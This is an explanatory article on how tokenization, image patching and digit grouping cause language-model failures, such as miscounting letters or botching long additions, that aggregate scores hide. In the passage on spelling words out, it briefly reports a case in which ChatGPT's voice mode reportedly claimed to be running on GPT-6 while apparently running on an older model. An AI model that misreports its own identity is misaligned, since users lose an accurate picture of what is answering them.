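# How Input Encoding Creates AI Failures That Average Scores Hide

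## How text, numbers and images are turned into model inputs

Input encoding converts text, images, video or sound into the numbers on which an AI model computes. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict how a text continues. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, single characters or single bytes. The model receives each token as a number rather than as letters. A vision-language model, which takes images along with text and answers in text, receives a picture as a grid of small squares of pixels called patches. Encoding also includes resizing images and adding the markers that separate speakers' turns in a chat.

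Users rarely notice this conversion, and it usually does no harm. But some inputs are converted badly, and a model may then fail on a question that it answers correctly when the same content is given in another form. These failures are easy to miss because developers mostly judge models by average scores over large test sets, which may contain few of the affected inputs.

### Building a tokenizer by merging pairs

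Early neural translation systems used a fixed list of whole words, typically 30,000 to 50,000, and had no good way to translate a word outside it. This was a particular problem in German, which forms long compounds freely. Working letter by letter avoids the problem but produces much longer sequences, which take more computation to process. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) instead adapted byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression method from 1994, to split words into frequent pieces. Most modern tokenizers still work this way, according to *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026).

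BPE starts from single characters. It counts every pair of adjacent units in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, then repeats both steps. The toy corpus that Sennrich and colleagues use contains "low" 5 times, "lower" 2 times, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. At the start, the pair "e" + "s" occurs 9 times, 6 of them in "newest" and 3 in "widest". The pair "s" + "t" also occurs 9 times, and the algorithm breaks the tie by merging the pair it found first.

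| Merge | Count of the pair | "low" | "lower" | "newest" | "widest" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | | l o w | l o w e r | n e w e s t | w i d e s t |
| e + s → es | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w es t | w i d es t |
| es + t → est | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| l + o → lo | 7 | lo w | lo w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| lo + w → low | 7 | low | low e r | n e w est | w i d est |

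Each merge changes the later counts. The pair "w" + "e" begins with 8 occurrences, only one behind the leaders, but it drops to 2 after the first merge because the second "e" of "newest" now belongs to "es". (The original code also puts an end-of-word mark after every word, so there a merge of "est" with that mark comes third. The example leaves the mark out.)

The only setting is the number of merges. The vocabulary, or list of all tokens, contains the starting alphabet plus one token for each merge, so the toy corpus's ten letters and four merges give fourteen tokens. Three more merges would add "ne", "new" and "newest", making the whole word "newest" a single token.

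To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lowest", which does not occur in the corpus, starts as l o w e s t. The four merges turn it into l o w es t, then l o w est, then lo w est, and finally low est, which is two tokens. If the vocabulary numbers the ten letters from 0 to 9 and the merged units from 10 to 13 in order of creation, the model receives the sequence 13, 11, which contains no letters.

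Real tokenizers follow the same procedure on a larger scale. They generally start from the 256 possible values of a byte, the basic unit of computer storage, so they can encode text in any script. The models in Tang and colleagues' work have vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,000 tokens, and OpenAI's public tokenizer software, *tiktoken*, averages about four bytes per token.

A model receives the numbers in a prompt as text, split into whatever pieces the tokenizer makes. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose tokenizer splits 1000000 into "100", "000" and "0", a grouping that matters for arithmetic. Nothing in the input marks these pieces as a quantity of one million.

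### Identity numbers and embeddings

The number 13 in the toy example is only a label. The model uses it to look up a row in a table that has one row for every token. That row, a long list of numbers, is the token's embedding. All further computation starts from the rows the model looks up. In the largest models trained for *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026), the table has about 100,000 rows of 1,536 numbers each.

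Each token's row in the embedding table begins as random numbers, which training adjusts so that the model predicts text better. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to end up with similar rows. But the standard design does not use a token's spelling to compute its row. Shuffling the tokens' identity numbers before training would not change what the model has to learn.

The model has to learn separately which letters each token stands for. Rabe and colleagues list sixteen forms of the word "strawberry", with different capitals, a space in front or a punctuation mark attached, and GPT-4's tokenizer needs 22 distinct tokens to write them all. The plain lower-case word becomes "str", "aw" and "berry". A full stop directly before it changes the first piece to ".str", and capitals produce pieces such as "RAW" and "ERRY". The model therefore receives different numbers for different forms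 and has to learn from its training data that they represent the same word.

*What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) points out that a model has no explicit access to the characters in a token, yet its embeddings come to carry a good deal of information about them. The paper attributes this partly to regularities of language (many English adverbs end in "y") and partly to the way tokenizers split related strings in different places. This information is indirect and incomplete, which is the usual explanation for models' trouble with counting letters.

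### One text, many token sequences

BPE loses nothing. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, describe a tokenizer as a pair of functions. The encoding function τ turns a text σ into a sequence of tokens, the decoding function κ turns tokens back into text, and

κ(τ(σ)) = σ for every text σ.

Two different texts never receive the same tokens, but many token sequences can decode to the same text. In the vocabulary of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the word "the" is token 1169, but the sequences 83, 258 ("t" and "he") and 400, 68 ("th" and "e") also decode to "the". The tokenizer's rules produce only one of these, called the canonical tokenization. A sequence δ is canonical exactly when decoding it (κ) and encoding the result (τ) returns the same sequence, so that τ(κ(δ)) = δ.

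In its canonical tokenization, GPT-2 splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", even though "Th" and "ing" are both in its vocabulary, because the tokenizer applies merges in a fixed order regardless of where a word naturally divides. The number of alternative token sequences grows exponentially with the length of a text. If developers always apply the tokenizer in the standard way, training includes none of these alternatives.

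BPE is reversible, but only with the tokenizer's vocabulary list, which is needed to turn 13, 11 back into "lowest". The model receives only the numbers, so it has to infer the spelling, even though the tokenizer and model together have lost no information.

### From pixels to patches

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the Vision Transformer, and most vision-language models now take in images in a similar way. After any resizing, the system cuts the image into squares that do not overlap. An image of H by W pixels and patches of P by P pixels give

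N = HW / P²

patches. With a 224-pixel square image and 16-pixel patches that makes 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each one holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model writes these out as one long list and multiplies the list by a matrix that it has learned in training, and the product is the patch's embedding. It then adds a further set of learned numbers for the patch's position, since the 196 squares would otherwise arrive without their arrangement.

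The model computes a patch's embedding directly from its pixel values, rather than using an ID number to look it up in a table as it does for a token. In the smallest version of the Vision Transformer, the embedding has 768 numbers, as many as the patch has pixel values. It can therefore preserve every pixel value, but training doesn't guarantee that it will.

The system is certain to lose detail earlier, when it shrinks the image. More patches require more computation, so providers limit how many an image may use. Anthropic's *Vision*, part of its Claude documentation, gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels and two levels of resolution. A screen image of 3840 by 2160 pixels shrinks to 2576 by 1449 on recent Claude models and to 1456 by 819 on the others. The smaller version has about one-seventh as many pixels as the original.

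The system may shrink an image even when neither side looks too long. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of a scanned A4 page of 1075 by 1520 pixels, which would need 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches, more than the 1,568 that the lower-resolution models allow. The system reduces the page to 924 by 1307 pixels, which removes about a quarter of the pixels, and then adds a blank strip along the bottom to bring the height to 1316, a multiple of 28.

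How much a system shrinks an image depends on the model and the settings. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels. By default, its GPT-6 Astra keeps all but enormous images at their original size, then rejects any that would need more than 30,000 patches. Even its "high" setting reduces an image of 2048 by 2048 pixels to 1600 by 1600, and its "low" setting fits every image within 512 by 512. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and 4 models use between 280 and 2,240 units for each image, depending on the setting, and 70 or 280 for each video frame.

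No program can undo this shrinking, because it can turn two different images into the same one. For example, if halving an image's width and height replaces each two-by-two block of pixels with its average, a fine checkerboard of black and white pixels and a plain mid-grey surface both come out as mid-grey everywhere. BPE never turns two different texts into the same sequence of tokens.

### Four ways an encoding can cause failure

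Token numbers preserve a word's spelling but do not show its letters. A model that receives 13, 11 can name the letters of "lowest" only if it has learned how both tokens are spelt. *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) directly compares this strawberry problem with a similar one in images. When the line between two areas of plain colour falls exactly on the border between two patches, each patch contains a single colour, and the edge exists only as a difference between them. The paper attributes both problems to a mismatch between the size of the encoding's units and the scale of the information the task needs. More training may help, as may giving each letter its own token.

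Resizing an image destroys information. If small print blurs into grey, a model may still guess a word from its surroundings, but it cannot read the word, and training will not restore the print. The same is true of the later frames of an animated image, because Claude processes only the first.

A failure can also start with a token that hardly appeared in training. In the toy vocabulary, after four merges, "es" occurs only inside "est" and "lo" only inside "low", so neither appears as a token in the encoded corpus. The single letters "l", "o", "s" and "t" don't appear as tokens either. All six still have identity numbers and rows in the embedding table. If someone typed "lost", the model would receive "lo", "s" and "t", three tokens whose meaning it had no chance to learn. Real vocabularies contain similar entries, called glitch tokens, which a model cannot reliably repeat or interpret,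 often because they were rare in its training data.

Some content can be encoded in several ways, and a model may treat these encodings differently even when each preserves all the information. A sentence can be split into its canonical tokens or into different ones, a word can follow a space or a bracket, a date can be written in two formats, and a photograph can come in two sizes. The resulting failures are inconsistencies, in which the model answers one version correctly and another incorrectly, although a person would say the question had not changed.

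An input may have more than one of these problems. For example, shrinking a scanned table blurs its digits and shifts its lines relative to the patch borders.

### Averages, slices and blind spots

An aggregate metric is one number that summarises performance over a whole test set, usually the share of correct answers. A slice is a set of test inputs that share a property, such as containing a ten-digit number. For slices that don't overlap and together cover the test set, overall accuracy is the average of their accuracies, weighted by size, so a model can fail badly on a small slice while its overall accuracy barely changes.

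Research on image classifiers supplies a definition of the slices worth worrying about. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, define a blind spot of a model f on a dataset D as a set of images Ψ that a person could describe with one concept and on which the model does much worse than on the rest:

p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D ∖ Ψ),

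where p is a measure of performance such as accuracy. The requirement of a common concept matters, because anyone can assemble a set with terrible accuracy by collecting a model's mistakes. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) illustrates the idea with a model that recognises tennis rackets in 86.6% of the images that also show people and in 41.2% of those that do not.

For encodings this definition is too wide. Rackets without people may be rarer in the training data, or harder to recognise for some other reason that has nothing to do with patches. The comparison that isolates the encoding is between two versions of the same content. With τ as the usual encoding and τ′ as an alternative, a set of inputs Ψ is a blind spot in this narrower sense when

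p(f after τ, Ψ) ≪ p(f after τ′, Ψ).

Changing how an input is encoded helps distinguish blind spots from missing knowledge and weak reasoning. Respacing a question or enlarging a scan will not give a model a fact it lacks, such as the birth year of an obscure chemist. A model that cannot carry out a long chain of deductions will usually fail however the premises are presented. But if a model misreads a figure on a full-page scan and reads it correctly in an enlarged crop from the original file, it already had the ability to read the figure, and the encoding was the obstacle.

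In practice, changing the encoding does not cleanly separate encoding errors from reasoning errors. Writing a word out letter by letter exposes the letters but also does part of the task, so any improvement is not due to the encoding alone. A capable model may spell out a word for itself before counting, and so answer correctly even though the usual encoding still hides the letters. Failure under both encodings does not rule out a problem with the usual one, because the alternative may be so unfamiliar to the model that it causes other errors.

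## Letters hidden inside tokens

The best-known encoding failure is miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry", an error that drew wide attention to chatbots in 2024. The usual explanation, that tokens hide the letters from the model, is only partly right, because large models can spell most words and also miscount things that their tokenizers do not hide.

### How a model learns to spell

A model has to learn spelling from text whose writers hardly ever mention it. Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, describe the difficulty in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let W be a word, C its letters and X the text around it in the training data. The word determines its letters completely, so I(W; C) is high. But nobody bothers to write that "apple" has two p's, because any reader can see it. The surrounding text therefore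 reveals almost nothing about the letters:

Î(X; C) ≪ I(W; C),

where the hat marks an estimate from actual text. Common-sense facts pose the same problem, since writers leave out what everyone already knows.

Token embeddings still contain some spelling information. Kaushal and Mahowald found it by training classifiers to tell from a token's embedding alone whether the token contains a given letter, such as whether "cat" contains an "a". Larger models generally gave better results, and the finding also held for the Arabic, Devanagari and Cyrillic scripts.

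To find out when this knowledge appears, Cosma and colleagues trained small models, with 10 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on artificial sentences. The vocabularies ranged from 256 to 32,768 entries, and within each one all the multi-letter tokens had the same length of 4, 6 or 8 letters. Twelve tasks, such as deleting every "r" from a sentence or writing it backwards, depended mainly on letters. Another seven, such as deleting a word, needed only whole tokens. None of the 19 tasks involved counting. Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed low for much of training and then rose abruptly, and the rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or its tokens were longer.

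The paper explains the jump with percolation theory, which describes how a network suddenly joins up as links accumulate. Here each token has a link to every letter it contains, and the model learns these links gradually. Scattered links are of little use, but once their number passes a threshold the model begins to generalise. The theory puts the jump at a number of training steps proportional to

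√(|V| · k),

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and k the number of letters per token. Dividing the training steps by this quantity made the jumps for different vocabularies coincide. By this formula, going from 256 tokens to 32,768 at the same token length delays the jump about elevenfold.

The small models did not learn the letters at all in 750,000 training steps on Wikipedia sentences split with the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenizers. Commercial models are far larger and do learn to spell, so this result is little evidence of how well they spell. The experiment does show that models learn spelling late, and that a bigger vocabulary delays it further. When the researchers added a small module that passed each token's letters to the model, it learned the letter tasks early at every vocabulary size, which is some evidence that the delay came from tokens hiding their letters.

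### From spelling to counting and locating

A model that can spell a word needs further steps to count its letters. To count the "r"s in "strawberry", it has to retrieve one from "str", none from "aw" and two from "berry", add them and produce the token "3". If it has learned only which letters each token contains, which is what Kaushal and Mahowald's classifiers tested, it will find an "r" in two of the three tokens and answer 2.

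Locating a letter requires different information. The last "r" in "strawberry" is at position 8, counting from zero. To calculate this from the tokens, a model needs the lengths of "str" and "aw", which add up to 5, and the position of the last "r" within "berry", which is 3.

*CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested both skills on more than 10,000 English words of 4 to 10 letters. The seven models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. The scores are therefore out of date, but they show how unequal the two skills were.

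| Model | Count one letter | Count distinct letters | Find first position | Find last position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 66% | 65% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 57% | 58% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81% | 45% | 54% | 41% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 47% | 43% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79% | 52% | 29% | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62% | 43% | 34% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 31% | 21% | 16% |
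| Average | 77% | 48% | 44% | 32% |

The strawberry-style question in the first column was by far the easiest. Uzan and Pinter suspect that developers had worked on it specifically after it drew publicity in 2024.

The 77% may also overstate the models' ability. A letter picked from an ordinary English word usually occurs once, so a model that always answers "1" will often be right. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage by making 1, 2 and 3 equally common as correct answers. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which had to answer without any working. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models gave the same answer to almost every question, typically "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers. Uzan and Pinter's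 results show a similar tendency, since letter-counting accuracy fell as the true count rose, most steeply for Mistral-7B.

Uzan and Pinter also examined which properties of a word were related to errors, using correlation coefficients, which range from −1 to 1 and are near 0 when two things are unrelated. The number of tokens in a word had almost no relation to accuracy when models counted a letter (−0.05 on average) or looked for its first position (0.00) or last position (−0.04). Word length correlated more strongly with accuracy, at around −0.2 for all three tasks.

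In the position tasks, models also tended to make more errors when the letter was in a longer token. For GPT-4o, the strongest model, token length predicted correctness better than the other five properties did, with a correlation of about −0.25 in both tasks. Across all seven models, the correlation averaged −0.23 for first positions and −0.15 for last positions, and other properties were better predictors. Even a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in correctness. A negative correlation makes sense, though, because a model must rely on memorisation to locate a letter deep inside a long token.

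The near-zero figures do not prove that tokenization is harmless. The models received every word in the benchmark as BPE tokens. Letters are hidden in a word split into three tokens much as they are in a single-token word, so comparing the two cannot show how a model would do if it received the letters.

A comparison with people gives a better idea of what the encoding costs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TASE*, gave more than 30 models ten tasks in English, Chinese and Korean, and had three native speakers of each language answer samples of the same questions. Averaged over all ten tasks, people scored 89% and the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 66%. Two of the tasks make a useful pair:

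| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count a whole word or character in a text | 89% | 96% | 99% | 58% |
| Count a letter or other component inside words or characters | 98% | 75% | 78% | 49% |

The two strongest models beat people at counting whole units but lost to them at counting the parts of units, as one would expect if the encoding shows only the whole units. However, the scores combine three languages, and computer text does not record the strokes and shapes that make up a Chinese character, so no tokenizer could reveal them.

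### Spelling a word out before answering

Reasoning models can get around the problem by spelling the word out. When a model writes "s, t, r, a, w" and so on in its working, each letter usually becomes its own token, which the model can refer back to. The model then needs only to spell the word correctly, which large models mostly do, and count the letters it has written.

*SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) measures how well models handle the individual characters inside tokens. Few people need a chatbot to count letters, so its ten tasks come from practical work that depends on single characters. Models had to follow a log of keystrokes, encode and decode ciphers, convert DNA and protein sequences, restore words with disguised letters, mask digits in phone and card numbers, line up tables, read tree diagrams, read maps, judge a board of Gomoku (five in a row) and spot the differences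 between two grids of symbols. The tasks deliberately require only simple reasoning, so that mistakes are more likely to come from misread characters.

In the results below, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 are the reasoning models.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild a text from keystrokes | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Convert biological sequences | 77% | 85% | 32% | 97% |
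| Read a map from the game Sokoban | 79% | 99% | 48% | 98% |
| Judge diagonal lines in Gomoku | 30% | 81% | 34% | 94% |
| Find differences between two grids (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Encode and decode ciphers | 30% | 43% | 25% | 40% |

The DeepSeek pair shows the same pattern and is the fairer comparison, because GPT-5 is much newer than GPT-4 and better in many other ways. Spelling was not always the obstacle in the keystroke task. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 could not rebuild a single text from the keystrokes, but when the direction was reversed and they had to write out letter by letter how a word appears on screen, they scored 90% and 86%.

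The cipher scores are low because a single wrong character makes the whole answer count as wrong. GPT-5's outputs were still 96% similar to the correct ones on average. Aligned tables are a real exception to the pattern. DeepSeek-R1 lined up 24% of them, while DeepSeek-V3 lined up 41%.

Spelling everything out takes many tokens. On the keystroke task, DeepSeek-V3 used 21 tokens per answer and DeepSeek-R1 used 2,102. To judge a Gomoku board, GPT-4 used 472 tokens and GPT-5 used about 11,600. Developers who pay by the token and users who are waiting for an answer therefore have strong reasons to limit the reasoning.

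Hou and colleagues tested what happens then by running one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high and low reasoning settings.

| Task | Score, high | Score, low | Tokens, high | Tokens, low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gomoku, diagonal lines | 97% | 42% | 15,259 | 2,310 |
| Gomoku, horizontal and vertical lines | 97% | 77% | 10,816 | 1,827 |
| Differences between two grids (F1) | 0.95 | 0.58 | 7,237 | 2,744 |
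| Words with disguised letters | 47% | 20% | 3,325 | 619 |
| Keystrokes | 97% | 95% | 1,997 | 676 |

Both columns use the same model and questions, so the drop is due to the shorter reasoning. It is largest for diagonals, where a model must track both the row and column of each stone, and very small for keystrokes, where the high setting used three times the tokens to gain two points. A user who tried only the keystroke task would conclude that the lower setting was safe.

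More reasoning does not always help, either. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate R1's reasoning, did worse on most of the tasks than a standard Qwen model of the same size. Hou and colleagues made this small model reason for a fixed number of tokens on biological sequences, cutting it off when it ran over and inserting the word "Wait" when it stopped early. Its answers improved as that number rose to about 2,000, then got worse as the model went back over its work and introduced mistakes. Zhao and colleagues also found that working step by step helped some models much more than others, raising GPT-3.5-turbo's average score from 12.8% to 18.5% but that of ByteDance's Doubao-lite only from 16.3% to 16.4%.

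Reasoning models have since made simple letter counting nearly routine. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a set of character tasks published in October, OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b counted characters correctly 97.2% of the time when it reasoned first and was given four worked examples. It scored 99.4% at recognising palindromes, but only 6.8% on index_to_span, a task that, judging by its name, asks for the text at given positions. The gap between counting and locating characters that Uzan and Pinter found in older models seems to persist in at least some newer ones.

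A 97% success rate still leaves about one wrong answer in 36, and not every product reasons before it answers. In September 2026 a video spread in which ChatGPT's voice mode counted three e's in "seventeen", which has four. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the chatbot said it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that voice mode ran on an older model, which could pass hard questions to a stronger one but had not done so. The user had no way to tell which model was answering. The chatbot also spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, and still counted three e's, so hidden letters are a poor explanation for the error, though one video proves little.

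### How much of the error comes from tokenization

The direct way to test the explanation is to show a model the letters and change nothing else. Zheng and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using strings of 5 to 10 characters that the tokenizer normally encodes as a single token. In 1,001 questions, they asked the model how many times the most common letter appeared in a string. It answered 66.5% correctly with the usual encoding and 73.5% when they split the input into single characters, without any further training.

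This is good evidence that the encoding causes some of the errors. The model, the questions and the text were identical, and a seven-point gain over 1,001 questions is unlikely to be due to chance. But the share of wrong answers fell by only about a fifth, from 33.5% to 26.5%, when every letter had its own token.

The experiment probably understates how much hidden letters hurt performance. Llama was not trained on text split this way, and the splitting caused new errors. On CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and letter-editing tasks, the same kind of splitting lowered Llama's score from 68.0% to 52.7%. Any such losses reduced the seven-point gain, so a model trained on single letters might gain more.

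Models also miscount when tokenization doesn't hide what they are counting. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) wrote "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asked five small models how often the word appeared. Each "apple" was one token. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Using commas instead of spaces fixed the count for two of the three models that had failed. When Venkatesh replaced one "apple" with "banana" and asked for the number of apples, all five models failed. Each condition was tested with very few prompts, so the study shows that such failures exist but not how common they are.

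Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*. Seven models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, counted the items in 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. Some lists held common English words, and others held random strings of letters and digits that took about four times as many tokens. All seven models counted the random strings more accurately than the common words, by between 7 and 24 percentage points, which is the opposite of what we would expect if splitting items into more tokens made counting harder. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, scored 70% on the common words and 92% on the random strings.

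The random strings were also more distinctive than the words, as Ait Hou and colleagues point out, and that may have made them easier to keep apart. So the result shows only that some other influence outweighed any harm from the extra tokens. The pattern of wrong answers is harder to reconcile with a fault in the encoding. On one set of lists, Qwen2.5-32B was right every time with 10 items and 5% of the time with 11, because it tended to answer with a nearby even number. Llama-3.1-70B mostly counted too low. The encoding does not suddenly hide an eleventh word, and an obstacle in the input common to both models would be unlikely to push one towards even numbers and the other towards low ones.

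Several of these studies examined where the count goes wrong inside the model, mainly by using linear probes. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's internal numbers to see whether they can read off a given fact. Ait Hou and colleagues recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of the cases where the model answered incorrectly. With shuffled labels, the probe recovered it in about 7%. For letters, Datta and colleagues could read the correct count at the end of a word with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, on words not used to fit the probe. Accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so part of the information was lost before that point.

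The last layers then made things worse. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the stock answer "1" by about 30%. Venkatesh found something similar in Llama-3.2-1B, where one block near the end of the network changed the leading candidate from 12 to 8, and switching that block off changed the final answer. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) offers an explanation for such losses. A model can store a count in a form that a probe reads almost perfectly but that the model's own output layer, which turns internal numbers into a choice of token, cannot use well. Reading the stored count through that layer gave the right answer at most 41.6% of the time.

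Probes can make a model look more capable than it is. A researcher fits the probe using the correct answers, so the probe may do some of the counting itself by combining scattered clues that the model never combines. Venkatesh's lists also use one token per item, so a longer list always means a longer prompt, and a probe could succeed by measuring prompt length. The experiments that alter the model or its input provide stronger evidence. They show that late processing can change an answer and that separating the letters helps somewhat, but they do not show that the model already contained a complete, usable count.

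The list experiments show that a model can fail to add up items correctly even when it can see every one. They don't involve letters, so they can't rule out tokenization as a cause of the "strawberry" error. A model that answers immediately can fail at retrieving the letters or at adding them up. For Llama-3.1-8B, the splitting experiment suggests that retrieval was the smaller problem.

The evidence that tokenization causes errors is stronger for questions about a letter's position. Accuracy falls as the token containing the letter gets longer. Most of the models in Uzan and Pinter's study failed on many of the same words when asked for a letter's last position, whereas their counting errors hardly overlapped. Tokenization is also a plausible cause of errors on boards and maps, where a tokenizer often merges several squares into one token. Hou and colleagues found DeepSeek-V3 misreading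 Gomoku boards in this way, but they based that diagnosis on case studies, not on a test with the squares encoded separately.

Asking how many r's are in "strawberry" is a poor test of tokenization, because a model may fail by misspelling the word or by miscounting the letters, and may succeed because it was trained specifically on this famous question. Asking for the position of a letter in words of equal length that the model's tokenizer splits in different places would isolate the effect of the encoding much better.

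## How digits are grouped and how numbers are written

A token hides its digits just as it hides its letters. Numbers add a further difficulty because a digit's value depends on its position. The 4 in 492 stands for four hundred only because two digits follow it. When a tokenizer splits a long number into pieces, the model has to determine how many digits follow each piece to get that piece's value.

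### Three ways to split a number

GPT-3's tokenizer, from 2020, treated digits like any other characters. It might have a token for 710 but not for 711, so two four-digit numbers could split in different places. Most developers have since adopted a fixed rule for splitting numbers.

| Rule | 8492079913 becomes | Models that use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One digit per token | 8 4 9 2 0 7 9 9 1 3 | Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
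| Groups of three from the left | 849 207 991 3 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Olmo 3 |
| Groups of three from the right | 8 492 079 913 | None of the above by default |

The older entries come from Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, and most of the newer ones from Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*. OpenAI's open-weight models also have a token for every number of one to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Accounts of Gemini conflict. A blog post, *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024), listed it among the models that group digits in threes.

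Anthropic does not publish Claude's tokenizer, but token counts imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 groups some digits. Reddy and colleagues counted 12 tokens for "922,436.38 + 4,359" on that model. The expression contains 12 digits and four other symbols, so it would take at least 16 tokens if each digit were a separate token. The count may differ for newer models, because Anthropic introduced a different tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, as the programmer Simon Willison noted.

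### The same sum in two groupings

In 8492079913 + 4877278482 = 13369358395, grouping digits in threes from the right splits each number where people put commas, so each column holds the same power of a thousand in both numbers and in the answer.

| From the right | Billions | Millions | Thousands | Units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First number | 8 | 492 | 079 | 913 |
| Second number | 4 | 877 | 278 | 482 |
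| Column sum with carry | 13 | 1369 | 358 | 1395 |
| Answer | 13 | 369 | 358 | 395 |

The units add up to 1395, so the model writes 395 and carries 1. Each token of the answer comes from one column plus a possible carry.

Grouping from the left also lines up the two numbers here, since both have ten digits. The answer has eleven digits, so all its group boundaries shift.

| From the left | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
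| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First number | 849 | 207 | 991 | 3 |
| Second number | 487 | 727 | 848 | 2 |
| Column sum with carry | 1336 | 935 | 1839 | 5 |
| Answer | 133 | 693 | 583 | 95 |

The first column gives 1336, but the first token of the answer can hold only 133. The 6 must start the second token, followed by the 93 from 935. Each later token also combines digits from two columns.

Singh and Strouse were the first to compare the two groupings systematically. They gave 90 addition problems with numbers of 7 to 9 digits to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with eight worked examples before each problem. OpenAI's service accepts only text, so they used commas in the numbers to force the right-hand grouping. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%, reducing its wrong answers from 22 to 2, and raised GPT-4's accuracy from 84.4% to 98.9%.

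Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, so commas probably don't help just because people write large numbers that way. Separators also add tokens, which give the model more computation before it answers, but that doesn't seem to explain the benefit either. When the researchers put separators at the left-hand boundaries, the extra tokens brought no improvement and often made GPT-3.5 worse.

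On a larger set of 1,300 problems with left-hand grouping, GPT-3.5 got 844 of 900 right when the answer was as long as the longer of the two numbers, but 33 of 400 right when the answer was one digit longer, as in the example above. In nearly all the failures, its first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. The fourth digit begins the second token, and in the example it is the leftover 6. The number of carries had no clear relation to accuracy, so these were not simply harder sums.

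In two-thirds of the 900 easier problems, the two numbers differed in length, so grouping digits from the left misaligned them with each other. GPT-3.5 still did well on these problems, so the errors seem to come from answers whose group boundaries match those of neither number.

Zheng and colleagues avoided commas by changing the tokens directly, as they had done for letter counting. Grouping digits from the right raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%, with no retraining. About three in five sums of two random ten-digit numbers have eleven digits, which may be why the usual grouping did so badly.

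This cut the share of wrong answers by about half, a much larger effect than the seven points the same model gained in letter counting. The 30% of answers that were still wrong must have other causes, which may include the unfamiliar grouping itself.

Short numbers avoid the alignment problem. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 98.5% to 100% accuracy on simple additions and subtractions for four models, three with multi-digit tokens and one with single digits. But even when a number fits in one token, the token hides its digits, and the model must learn them. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) had Llama 3 8B compare numbers below 1,000 that differed in a single digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed and 92% when the hundreds did. A model that compared sizes on a continuous scale should do far better when the hundreds differ.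 This suggests that Llama recovers the individual digits from the token and sometimes gets one wrong.

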